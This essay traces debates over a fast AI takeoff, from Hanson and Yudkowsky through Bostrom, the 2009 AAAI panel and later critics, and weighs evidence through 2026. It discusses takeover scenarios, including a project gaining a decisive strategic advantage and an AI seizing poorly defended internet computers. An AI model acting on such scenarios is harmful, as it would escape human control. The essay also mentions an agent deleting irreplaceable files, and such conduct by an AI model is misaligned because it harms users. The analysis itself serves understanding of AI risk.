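Yudkowsky mainly objected to the extrapolation itself. He described history as the work of optimizers, processes that search a huge range of possibilities and find the rare ones that work. Evolution, the first optimizer, produced cats, but cats don't improve evolution, so it kept working in much the same way. Rare but important exceptions, such as sex, changed how evolution itself works. Later the human brain became the main optimizer. People used it to develop farming, writing and science, but nobody has yet redesigned the brain. In his account, growth sped up because each discovery made others possible, while the optimizers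 making the discoveries stayed nearly constant.

An AI that can rewrite its own code removes that constant. Yudkowsky gave the example of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. The distance covered grows linearly if the labourer's speed is steady, but exponentially if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered. He expected a self-improving AI either to be too weak to improve itself much, like a chimpanzee told to redesign its brain, or to take off. He answered the common objection that each improvement might be exponentially harder than the last by arguing that evolution, working at a roughly constant rate, had not needed exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to humans.

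He therefore thought a growth curve from one side of this change was a poor guide to growth on the other. Computer chips had improved at a regular pace for decades while human engineers designed them. If minds running a million times faster took over the design, he expected the pace to quicken, though he wouldn't say by how much. He also asked how the same forecast could hold whatever the next big innovation was. If it were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe the economy would double every seven years. A doubling time of one month seemed to him far too fast if the innovation was these drugs, and far too slow if it was a superintelligence.

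Hanson replied that his estimate averaged over everything the next innovation might be. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

### Hanson's answer: the theory is untested

Hanson wrote that he was using ideas about innovation that thousands of researchers had tested over decades, while Yudkowsky was using a theory of his own. He tried to test that theory against the history of growth. If changes to the optimizer matter most, he reasoned, human culture should have caused a much larger jump in growth than anything since, with the next largest coming from writing and science. But the jumps that came with humans, farming and industry look similar in size.

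The causes don't match well either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help anyone grow food. Hanson thought people took up farming once they had learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that the industrial revolution came from new networks of specialists, which needed a large, dense economy.

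Yudkowsky answered that Hanson was reading too much into what he had written, and that he hadn't thought of farming when he listed the major innovations. He considered farming important because it fed many more brains and eventually supported cities, where people invented writing. He also denied that economic growth measures what his theory is about. In his example, a wolf that hunts 20% better but burns 10% more energy may replace its rivals and leave fewer wolves alive. Hanson replied that he hoped Yudkowsky could connect his ideas to some other data if he couldn't connect them to the historical record.

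Hanson won this exchange on evidence, because Yudkowsky's theory was compatible with any growth record and so got no support from the record. But Yudkowsky could cast doubt on the extrapolation without relying on his whole theory, just by arguing that a trend may not outlast its cause. Hanson conceded much of that point when he gave odds that the pattern would break.

### How much the record can support

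Three eras give only two jumps, one four times the size of the other, and Hanson's 1998 paper shows how loosely they constrain a forecast. He fitted two models with similar average errors (1.7% and 1.8%), but the one he preferred implied a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the other allowed anything from under three weeks to four years. When he refitted both using only data up to 1900, his preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold by 2000 and the other predicted 35-fold, compared with actual growth of 37-fold.

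The early data are also thin. Hanson had only a few population estimates for the whole hunting era, and he later conceded in *Testing My Growth Model* that the evidence on it was "pretty poor". Much of Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* discusses whether anyone can estimate historical growth rates well. Häggström thought Hanson had too few data points and too little explanation of why the pattern should continue. Hanson himself was fairly modest, writing in the abstract of the final paper that the record "weakly suggests" a new era within a century.

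The choice of cases is also open to dispute. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained of "reference class tennis". One critic had classed the intelligence explosion with beliefs in a coming new world, which had allegedly never come true, while Hanson classed it with farming and industry and got a very different forecast.

Hanson's evidence that first-mover advantage has declined consists of four cases, from many-celled organisms to industry. Four numbers in random order will fall steadily only one time in 24, so the decline is some evidence of a trend. But Hanson gave no figures that would rank the first two cases, which were both close to total takeovers, so the order is less certain than that suggests. A record this short also can't produce a probability below 1%. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for short records, adds one success and one failure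 to the count. Even if we leave out the two early takeovers and count only farming and industry, the rule gives a one in four chance of a takeover next time. That figure is crude, but it shows that Hanson's 1% must come mostly from his other reasons, which were the slow progress of hand-coded AI, his expectation that emulations would arrive first, and his belief that innovations come in many small pieces that rivals share.

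Hanson disputes the premise of a sudden jump to overwhelming power, which lowers the estimate of catastrophe. In the invented calculation that gave 0.18, replacing the chance that AGI arrives and then jumps with Hanson's 1% gives 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0072, which is below Yudkowsky's threshold. The slower path, with its one in ten chance of catastrophe, still adds about 0.049.

The history of economic growth has little bearing on that one-in-ten estimate. Hanson thought that robots well integrated into our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us, much as short people don't conspire to murder tall ones. But he also thought wages could fall too low for most people to live on, and an economy that doubles every month would leave little time to correct mistakes. He agreed that the risk justified having some people work out how to make machine intelligence friendly.

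## Robin Hanson's argument that one project could not outpace the world

Hanson's second argument was about what intelligence is and how people improve software. He set it out in the later posts of the 2008 debate and defended it against Yudkowsky in person in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. He restated it in 2014 after reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By then he had gone through a few dozen reviews of the book, and only two mentioned what he saw as its big problem. He admitted that this made it look as if he was the one who was wrong, and asked readers what he was missing.

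Hanson had always found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at nearly all mental tasks, but he doubted foom, or a "local explosion", in which a project with a tiny share of the world's resources overpowers everyone else within weeks.

### Thousands of modules

Hanson thought "intelligence" was just a name for being good at mental tasks, averaged over many of them. The brain does these tasks with many modules, specialized parts that evolution has refined. Most tasks use many modules at once, so a person with a few unusually good ones will do a little better at almost everything. Hanson thought this was enough to explain why some people seem smarter in general. If he was right, intelligence is not a single thing that an AI could increase.

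He thought software worked the same way. Programmers had spent decades building libraries of modules, and much of their work was rewriting existing modules for slightly different settings, because software tends to break outside the setting it was written for. People were still bad at writing software that matched the brain's modules or that wrote other software. Good ideas usually had to wait until hardware was cheap enough to run them.

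Hanson argued that a machine that innovates much better than everyone else, across a wide range of tasks, would need much better versions of thousands of modules. He thought building them would take far more innovation than a project on the scale of the ones that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

Hanson compared the idea of one project inventing superintelligence to a mistake somebody might have made in the year 1000. Knowing that something powerful called "industry" was coming, and that it involved iron and coal, this person might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry, carrying it into the town square and ordering everyone to bow down. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and is spread over thousands of places.

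The comparison assumes that AI will resemble industry. Someone in 1900 who imagined that a single bomb could destroy a city would have been right. Hanson could reply that building the first such bomb took more than a hundred thousand people.

### What lets a leader pull away

In November 2008 Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best firm gets ahead when several compete to make the next lawnmower or cell phone. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and proposed more, many of which Hanson then added. The table gives the factors that matter most for AI, taken from the book Hanson and Yudkowsky later published.

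| Widens the leader's advantage | Narrows it |
|---|---|
| Firms start with very different resources | Firms need inputs from one another, so suppliers share the winner's gains |
| Winning once makes it easier to win again | Information leaks, and rivals copy the best design |
| Whoever arrives first can cheaply grab and defend something valuable | Firms share standards, which makes leaked information easier to use |
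| Quality depends on a few crucial choices | Quality depends on many small choices |
| A firm's output quickly becomes its own input | Rivals own parts of one another, or want the same things |

Yudkowsky called the last factor on the left "recursivity". He thought recursivity and the advantage of earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he didn't see why AIs would gain more from earlier wins than a human team of toolmakers would. Yudkowsky also gave an example of grabbing something first. An AI that seizes all the poorly defended computers on the internet can keep other AIs off them, whereas many people can use a good design at the same time.

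So the two men had a shared checklist and disagreed about how AI would score on it.

Some invented numbers show why Hanson put so much weight on the project's size. Suppose a project does one ten-thousandth of the world's software research, keeps its results secret and uses everything that others publish. Its lead grows only by its own contribution, so after a year it is ahead by a ten-thousandth of what the world achieved that year, or about 53 minutes' worth of progress. To gain a year's lead in a year, its researchers would have to be 10,000 times as productive as everyone else's. Secrecy would also cost it money, as Hanson pointed out, because a firm that sells its improvements can spend the revenue on making more.

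The productivity advantage a project would need depends heavily on its share of the world's AI research. A company that does a tenth of that research could gain a year's lead with a tenfold productivity advantage. Hanson's argument therefore applies much more strongly to a few people in a basement than to a giant company.

### Content or architecture

Hanson thought that an AI's content (its knowledge and skills) matters more than its architecture (its overall design). He said that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another, and that researchers mostly rediscovered variations on old designs.

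In a 2008 post, "I Heart Cyc", Hanson praised Cyc, a project led by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Lenat's staff were typing common-sense facts into an enormous database by hand, in a logical form that a program could reason with. Lenat had concluded from his earlier program Eurisko that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. He thought people therefore had to supply knowledge until a machine had enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson found this reasonable and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

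Yudkowsky thought Cyc was mostly bogus. He proposed testing an AI by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc would be left with a web of meaningless symbols that it could check for consistency, so he concluded that it had never known anything about the real world.

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky argued that the right architecture lets a mind gather its own content. Other animals had millions of years longer than humans to build up their skills, and humans overtook them anyway. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thought most of the difference lay in the algorithms. He guessed that around ten major insights, possibly as few as one or two, separated the AI of the time from one that could take off. He did not expect hardware to hold a project back either, because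 in 2008 he had estimated that a desktop computer of that year, and maybe one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

Hanson replied that humans had pulled so far ahead because they could pass on what they learned. He asked the audience to imagine a group of people with better brain architecture than ours, left in a forest without our accumulated knowledge. He thought the rest of us would still outcompete them.

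Hanson is probably right about the forest, but an AI could read what humans have written, so the question is how well its architecture lets it learn from text. The chimpanzee comparison doesn't settle this. It shows that a modest change in the brain can eventually open a huge gap, but humans took hundreds of thousands of years to open theirs, so it doesn't show that a gap can open in weeks.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson said that research on human uniqueness traces culture and language to several modest improvements in the brain. He said his view of intelligence could change if he saw evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates, or examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system.

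### Bostrom's flat lines

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom graphed one project's AI rising past two levels of ability, first that of one adult with today's tools and then that of all humanity today combined. The AI reaches a "crossover" somewhere along the way, after which its own work drives most of its improvement. Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes to days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

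Bostrom also needed to show that the second project would not be close behind. He compared the delay between projects to the years or decades between one country's first nuclear weapon or rocket and the next country's. If the leader is years ahead and the takeoff lasts months, its takeoff ends before anyone else's begins. The leader then has what he called a decisive strategic advantage, and could become a "singleton", a single power that rules the world.

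Hanson objected to the flat lines because the rest of the world would be improving its software too, with the same hardware and many of the same tools. If better software makes it easier to write better software, that helps everyone, and the project gains on the world only if the effect is much stronger inside it. He asked what could give one small project such an advantage when everyone else was already trying as hard as they could. A few months later he added that Bostrom had listed some factors that would raise or lower the chance of foom but had given no argument for expecting it.

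One reader of Hanson's blog replied that big changes often come from a new question and need no new tools. Ignaz Semmelweis cut deaths in a Vienna maternity clinic by having doctors wash their hands, and Malcolm McLean changed world trade with the shipping container. An AI that is better at finding such ideas would not need thousands of better modules. This is a good objection to Hanson's picture of innovation, but neither example supports the case for a takeover. Most doctors rejected Semmelweis's idea during his lifetime. Container shipping took a couple of decades to spread, and McLean's competitors adopted it too.

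### The exception for brain emulations

Hanson did allow for one kind of sudden gain, from copying human brains. A nearly working copy is not much use, but a fully working one has all of a person's skills from the first day. The scan would copy the brain's thousands of modules, so nobody would have to build them. He described this as moving a lot of intelligence from people into machines, which could happen quickly, whereas creating intelligence could not. Bostrom thought that AI software would probably arrive before emulations, and that if emulations came first without producing a singleton, a later software explosion would.

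Brain scanning has progressed much more slowly than machine learning. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that this probably makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. The case for gradual progress no longer depends on Hanson, since the AI researcher Paul Christiano revisited some of his arguments in 2018 and added new ones.

### Hanson's odds

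Hanson first gave a figure for foom in the 2008 debate, when he put the chance below 1%. He gave no number in his 2014 post. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that the chance was not zero but that Yudkowsky and others overestimated it.

Hanson gave odds again in 2023, soon after Yudkowsky told the Bankless podcast that humanity was almost certainly doomed. The commentator Richard Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that Hanson put the chance of a fast AI takeoff ending the world at less than 1%. Hanson has also written "much less than one percent", because he thinks the scenario requires too many unlikely things to happen together. An AI would have to find a far faster way to improve itself, and the method would have to keep working over a wide range of tasks and an enormous range of ability. The AI would also have to turn from a tool into an agent, and its goals would have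 to change radically as it grew. The 2023 odds seem to be his latest.

The first figure covers a jump to overwhelming power, while the later ones also require that the machine's goals go wrong.

Four steps with a 30% chance each would have a 0.8% chance of all happening if they were independent, but they are not. An AI that has found a general way to make itself vastly more capable seems more likely than an ordinary program to be acting on its own, so the later steps may be much more probable than they seem in isolation.

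Hanson told Hanania that the burden of proof was on the people who expect foom. He said a corporation is already a kind of superintelligence, since it can do far more than any one person, and corporations improve themselves. None has taken over the world, because each is a small part of an economy in which everybody else is improving too. He made a similar point about the dangerous genie who grants a wish too literally. The story sounds frightening because it has only one genie. A machine among a million others of equal power would have to carry out its task without angering them.

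Hanson's comparison with firms is weaker than he made it sound. A firm consists of people who think at human speed, and it can't copy its best engineer ten thousand times overnight. His point about the million genies is stronger, though humans might not do well in a world where a million powerful AIs bargain mainly with one another.

According to Hanania, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually conquer the earth, and that the planet's future rulers are very unlikely to be much like us. So his 1% estimate covers only a sudden takeover by one machine. If the gradual replacement of humanity also counts as a catastrophe, he gives catastrophe a high probability. Hanson and Yudkowsky don't seem to share a definition of doom, which makes their estimates hard to compare.

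### What language models did to the argument

Hanson and Yudkowsky made enough claims about the near future for later events to test some of them.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would hand-entered knowledge like Cyc's be important? | Probably | Almost certainly not | It has not been |
| Which would come first, brain emulations or AI software? | Emulations, by a small margin | AI software | AI software |
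| Could different AIs easily share what they learn? | Yes, as designs converge | Only with great difficulty | Partly |
| Could one AI's improvements be used in another? | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Would AI need enormous computing power? | Yes | Probably not | Yes |

Hanson's worst mistake was expecting AIs that could use Cyc's database to arrive well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. He called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Companies later built language models by feeding huge amounts of ordinary writing into a general-purpose neural network, without using Cyc.

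This also counts against the idea of separate modules. One network, trained in one way, learned to translate, write programs and answer legal questions without a team to build each skill. Yudkowsky wrote years later that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was simpler and more general than even he had expected. He recalled arguing that people design cars even though the human brain has no special region for it. But in the published debate he predicted only that a human-level AI would work across many domains, and did not clearly say that a simple architecture would be enough.

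Hanson's view of how easily AI projects could share advances held up better. He had pointed out that most new technologies start in many forms, such as steam-powered cars and mail sent through air tubes, before engineers settle on one. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs with the same design, after each saw an apple for the first time, would store the idea in what amounted to different languages. Since then, researchers have largely settled on one design, the transformer, for text, images and speech, so a better way to train transformers is useful to nearly everyone in the field.

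Direct sharing between machines is more limited. Researchers can average the numerical weights of two models and get a working model, but generally only if both were trained from the same original, and companies mostly train new models from scratch. Knowledge leaks more through publications, staff who change jobs, and the models' own answers. By 2023, for example, hobbyists were improving small open models by training them on text generated by GPT-4.

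On computing power, events have so far favoured Hanson. After the 2011 debate he wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, largely because graphics chips let its makers build a much bigger network. Developers have been increasing the scale ever since. They have also found much more efficient algorithms, so a given level of ability takes less and less computing power. The desktop computer Yudkowsky had in mind may still turn out to be enough for a human-level mind, but nobody has reached that level of ability by starting with small machines and clever ideas.

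The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go without studying human games, and became stronger than the versions that had. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that an AI could quickly discard what people had learned over centuries. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, since he had always expected quick progress from narrow tools. Language models are much more general, and they learned from a large part of everything people have written. So human content mattered, as Hanson said, but a general architecture could absorb it in months, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view.

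The number of insights is also hard to score. The transformer was a single idea with enormous effects. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4 as improving on its predecessor in hundreds of small ways.

Hanson's conclusion can still hold if he was mostly wrong about modules and mostly right about sharing. Rivals keep one project from outpacing the world by having similar tools and soon learning what it knows, and they could do this even if the machines had no modules.

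### How far behind the followers are

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. The time it takes a downloadable model to match the best private one is a rough measure of how fast capabilities spread.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open models lag behind private ones. For each downloadable model, he looked up its score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first private model on public sale that had scored at least as high. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, also Chinese and the strongest open model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November and 93 days behind when Raschka wrote. Amazon's Ergo, the best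 American open model, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements are mostly similar. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, estimated an average delay of three months. By September 2026, Epoch AI's average had risen to about four months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla's own estimate was 4.4 months, based on how long a task each kind of model can complete.

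These estimates may be too low. In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, the delay was 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, on purpose or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

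Even ten months is far less than the years or decades Bostrom had in mind. A project with a three-month lead would have to complete its takeoff within three months to finish alone, which requires a takeoff near the fast end of Bostrom's scale. By this measure, the world of 2026 looks much more like the one Hanson expected than the one in Bostrom's graph, and nothing resembling a basement project has overtaken everyone else.

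But how far a delay of a few months puts followers behind depends on how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla estimated that the length of task the private models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, a leader 4.4 months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as its followers can. Suppose AI research sped up until that length doubled every two weeks, and the followers still needed 4.4 months to catch up. The leader would then be more than nine doublings ahead, able to handle tasks about 750 times as long.

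The lag might shrink as the leader speeds up, because followers would have AI researchers of their own. Hanson's argument depends on this, but the evidence so far comes from a period of slower growth, so we can't tell from it whether the lag will shrink. Leaks also depend partly on people's decisions. Companies could stop publishing their weights, and the American government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 before deciding against it.

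The leading AI companies are also far larger than the small team in the scenario Hanson disputed. The larger a company's share of the world's AI computing power, the smaller the productivity advantage it needs to pull ahead of the rest.

### From "centuries" to now

Hanson wrote in 2014 that as hardware got cheaper and libraries grew, software might rival human abilities "in centuries". In 2019 he still told AI Impacts that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He saw the enthusiasm of the time as another in a series of booms going back decades, each started by impressive demonstrations. He thought AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a real leap but no bigger than others in the history of computing. He also said that experienced researchers uniformly thought they were not close.

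Hanson's view of how progress happens made him confident that AI would not arrive unexpectedly early. He agreed that if AI depended on a single breakthrough that could come at any moment, with an average wait of 200 years, the half-percent chance of it coming next year would justify some safety work right away. But if progress comes in many small steps, the total time is much easier to predict, and a field with most of the way still to go will not finish in five years. As evidence for this, he pointed to academic citations, of which the few most famous papers get only a small part, and to locomotives, whose speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly.

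Hanson concluded that it was too early to put much effort into AI safety. He said that asking people in 2019 to build a research field for it was like asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. If people waited, they would know more and have more resources. He also worried that the public would get used to false alarms and ignore a real one. Someone could accept this objection to acting now and still believe that the risk is large.

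The advice depended on a timeline that now looks badly wrong. Mozilla reports that the best private models can handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours. In November 2026, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated how far AI still has to go. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil, the more cautious of the two, gives about a 20% chance of AI that surpasses every human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040, only 21 years after Hanson's interview. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. On either forecast, it was worth starting in 2019 on a field that takes a decade to build.

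AI could arrive earlier than Hanson expected without one project outpacing the world, so the failure of his timeline doesn't refute his doubts about foom. It does count against the view of intelligence behind those doubts, since he expected AI to take centuries partly because he thought there were so many separate pieces to build.

Hanson now writes mainly about other dangers. Most of his blog posts in September and October 2026 were about what he calls cultural drift. He worries that modern societies keep changing their values and habits without any feedback to weed out the bad changes. He still writes about AI occasionally, as in his 25 September post "Don't Other AIs", whose title means that people shouldn't treat AIs as an alien group.

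## Leading AI researchers who called the danger remote, 2009 and 2014

Like Hanson, who put human-level AI centuries away, most leading AI researchers thought it was very far off. Some said so publicly in reply to fears of catastrophe, through their professional society in 2009 and in essays in late 2014, after Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had warned the public about AI.

### The panel at Asilomar

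In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft scientist, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society. He had been a friend of I. J. Good, who proposed the intelligence explosion. According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Horvitz recalled that Good called many of his own ideas "partly baked", and noticed that people outside the field were now studying the intelligence explosion like a Bible. He thought researchers should find out whether they could do anything to prevent a bad outcome, even if they considered the scenarios crazy, so he convened the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures.

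Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The 25 participants included Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni, all prominent in the field. AAAI lists three subgroups, led by David McAllester on the pace of AI and human control over it, Milind Tambe on the nature and timing of disruptive advances, and David Waltz on ethics and law. After months of email and phone calls, 19 participants met in February 2009 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. The chairs chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA.

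In August 2009, Horvitz and Selman published an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning attention to shorter-term problems.

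The panel still recommended some sensible safety measures, most of which SI's supporters would have welcomed. The panelists agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable for minimizing unexpected outcomes. Tambe's subgroup wanted machines that could better explain their reasoning, goals and uncertainties to people. It also wanted researchers to prepare for malicious software that learns, before anyone had evidence of such crimes.

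Some panelists also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and a classification of its possible forms, to help researchers judge how likely each form was. The panel recommended reassuring the public about the odds even though some of its members wanted the research needed to estimate them.

### What the interim report left out

Horvitz and Selman gave no probability or time frame. A "low likelihood" could mean one in twenty or one in a million. Many people would call the Oxford conference's median of 5% low, and the interim report doesn't show whether the panel disagreed with that estimate.

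AAAI had asked the panel to consider the timing of AI's possible successes, and Tambe's subgroup had timing in its title. The interim report's section on that subgroup covers privacy, collaboration between people and machines, and criminal misuse, but contains no dates. Some panelists thought human-level AI could take 1,000 years and others said 20, according to Advancing Technologies' *Artificial Intelligence Update 28* (2009), a blog post about a New Scientist article.

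The subgroup on control also proposed to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" with the public, but Horvitz and Selman didn't explain that rationale. They came closest when they contrasted AI with biology in 1975, when biologists had suddenly learned to modify genes and had halted some experiments while they discussed the dangers. They wrote that AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, which its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. Such gradual progress is a reason to think there was no emergency in 2009, but it gives little indication of what would happen once the machines were capable.

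The New Yorker's account of the meeting offers more of the reasoning. The explosion idea assumed answers to questions that nobody could answer. Does intelligence have an upper limit? Can better software make up for a lack of experience? Can a program rewrite itself without crippling itself? No programmer had ever written code that could substantially improve itself. These are good grounds for doubting a confident forecast of an explosion. They are equally good grounds for doubting a confident forecast that there won't be one, and the panel wanted to give the public something close to that. (Paul Allen and Drew McDermott later offered actual arguments that self-improvement need not accelerate.)

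In his best-known comment at the time, Horvitz told The New York Times that the technologists making the predictions were replacing religion, and that their ideas resembled the Rapture, the belief of some Christians that God will take the faithful up to heaven. Romanowsky (2009) quoted the remark in a short article and noted that a report on the conference was due later that year.

The AAAI panel's final report seems never to have appeared. The 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*, in the book *Singularity Hypotheses*, still states that the panel had not yet issued its final report. In June 2026 AAAI's page on the panel offered only the interim report and the slides from a conference briefing.

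The reprint came with two replies. Itamar Arel, a machine learning researcher, thought the interim report reflected the field's frustration at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that one might still come fairly soon. He named deep learning, then a small specialty, as a promising idea from neuroscience. He wrote that dismissing the scenarios might one day prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". The novelist Vernor Vinge, who had popularized the idea of a singularity, was more relaxed and agreed with the panel that people should work on better ways to collaborate with machines.

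### Dissent on the panel

Although McAllester's subgroup had suggested the message of reassurance, he did not share the mood. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recorded McAllester's views in *The Singularity* (Computational Complexity, 2009). McAllester wouldn't commit to a date, but said that computers could outthink humans within the next couple of decades and definitely would eventually. He expected that people would first be able to converse easily with computers, which they would notice when automated help systems became helpful. Later, a computer would improve itself and the improved version would do the same, starting a chain reaction.

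Fortnow disagreed for a different reason than the panel. He believed that people think in ways no computer ever can, so he expected no singularity at all. One of his readers compared him to the chemists who once believed that nobody could make organic compounds in a laboratory.

That November McAllester told a newspaper that the singularity had a 10% chance of happening within 25 years and a 90% chance within 75 years, and called it "an incredibly dangerous scenario". He later told The New Yorker that claiming to be 99% certain of safety for fifty years felt like hubris to him. So the man who led the panel's work on control was unwilling to say the danger fell below Yudkowsky's 1% threshold, at least over fifty years.

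Selman told The New Yorker that the prevailing attitude was "it's all academic—it's not going to happen". The word "overall" in the interim report is therefore accurate, but it hides a wide disagreement. Six panelists joined the chairs to present the panel's work at a conference in July 2009. IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) shows that McAllester was not one of them.

### Brooks: centuries away

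Five years later the roboticist Rodney Brooks told people to relax. He had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay Robohub reprinted from his company's website, he argued that nobody was anywhere near building a very intelligent machine. Despite the title, he wasn't making Karnofsky's argument that such a machine could remain a tool.

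Brooks argued that people were worried because they misunderstood what deep learning had achieved. A network could learn to pick out cats in videos, but it did not know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals. He thought the Roomba might have more intention than any other robot. When it hears dirt rattling in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise stops. But it doesn't know that people or houses exist, and it can't tell a person from any other obstacle.

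Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to connect a robot like that to a program with broad knowledge, such as IBM's Watson, because the technical difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. Twenty years of typing facts into Cyc had not produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

Brooks didn't expect faster computers to close the gap either. People had been flying winged aircraft for more than a hundred years before engineers got one to land on a branch like a bird. They had needed a better mathematical understanding of how a wing stalls. A malevolent AI would need to understand the world directly, have hands or tools better than ours, and know people well enough to outwit them. Brooks thought each of these was much harder than landing on a branch, and that together they would probably take thousands of scientists and engineers centuries. He thought a machine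 might have "the intentionality of a lizard" within thirty years, with spectacular luck.

On timing, Brooks cited a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and the predictions tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever people made them. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". Commenters on a post called *Rodney Brooks talks about Evil AI and mentions MIRI* thought that was a fair summary, but one found him a little glib and would not rule out a surprise breakthrough within 25 years.

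The study is a problem for Brooks's argument, because if experts can't predict when AI will arrive, then his "centuries" is also a guess. In the same essay, he called it a mistake to worry for the next few hundred years and called the time scale "a completely open question."

Brooks was also arguing against a claim SI hadn't made, since SI feared indifferent machines rather than malevolent ones. But an indifferent machine would still need to understand people well enough to get past them, so his list of missing abilities was more relevant than his remarks about evil.

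### Etzioni: intelligence without autonomy

Oren Etzioni, who had served on the AAAI panel, wrote a reply to Musk and Hawking in December 2014. He ran Seattle's Allen Institute for AI, which Paul Allen had founded that year. According to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*, part of the institute's purpose was to counter alarming messages about AI.

In the extracts collected in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Etzioni mainly objected that people confuse intelligence with autonomy. He compared an AI that pursues its own purposes to a calculator that starts making its own calculations. He also pointed out that the programs of the day couldn't read elementary school textbooks or pass a science test for ten-year-olds, and he expected much of what is easy for a child to stay hard for software for many years. He warned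 that constraining AI out of fear could lead to deaths by delaying its benefits.

The argument over tool AI had already exposed a weakness in the first point. Intelligence doesn't require autonomy, but people can add it, and Etzioni knew this better than most. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld wrote one of the first papers on how to stop software agents from doing harm. In their example, somebody tells an agent to free up space on a disk, and it deletes irreplaceable files. The agent carries out the instruction in a way nobody wanted, without malice or any purposes of its own. SI worried about the same problem on a larger scale.

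He told The New Yorker that most of the disagreement was about time scale. He said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." in the next five to ten years, but most computer scientists would accept that it could happen in a million years. He admitted he might be wrong and asked for evidence. On a panel after one of Bostrom's talks, he got a laugh by saying that the talk contained no data, though he acknowledged that the subject made this unavoidable.

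### The replies

Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, answered people who said there would be no risk for centuries with a story about nuclear physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had shown how much energy atoms hold, said that anyone who expected to get power from them was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard read this in the papers the next day and, less than 24 hours after Rutherford's remark, thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which refuted it.

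The story does show that a leading expert's "never" can be very unreliable. It is weaker evidence about how soon a breakthrough will come, since Russell chose a famous failure, and physicists have also rightly dismissed many ideas. Turning Szilard's insight into a bomb still took twelve years and an enormous government project. AI also didn't quite follow Russell's pattern. He told The New Yorker that reaching AI would take more breakthroughs, which could happen overnight, but much of the progress that followed came from running fairly old ideas on far more computing power and data.

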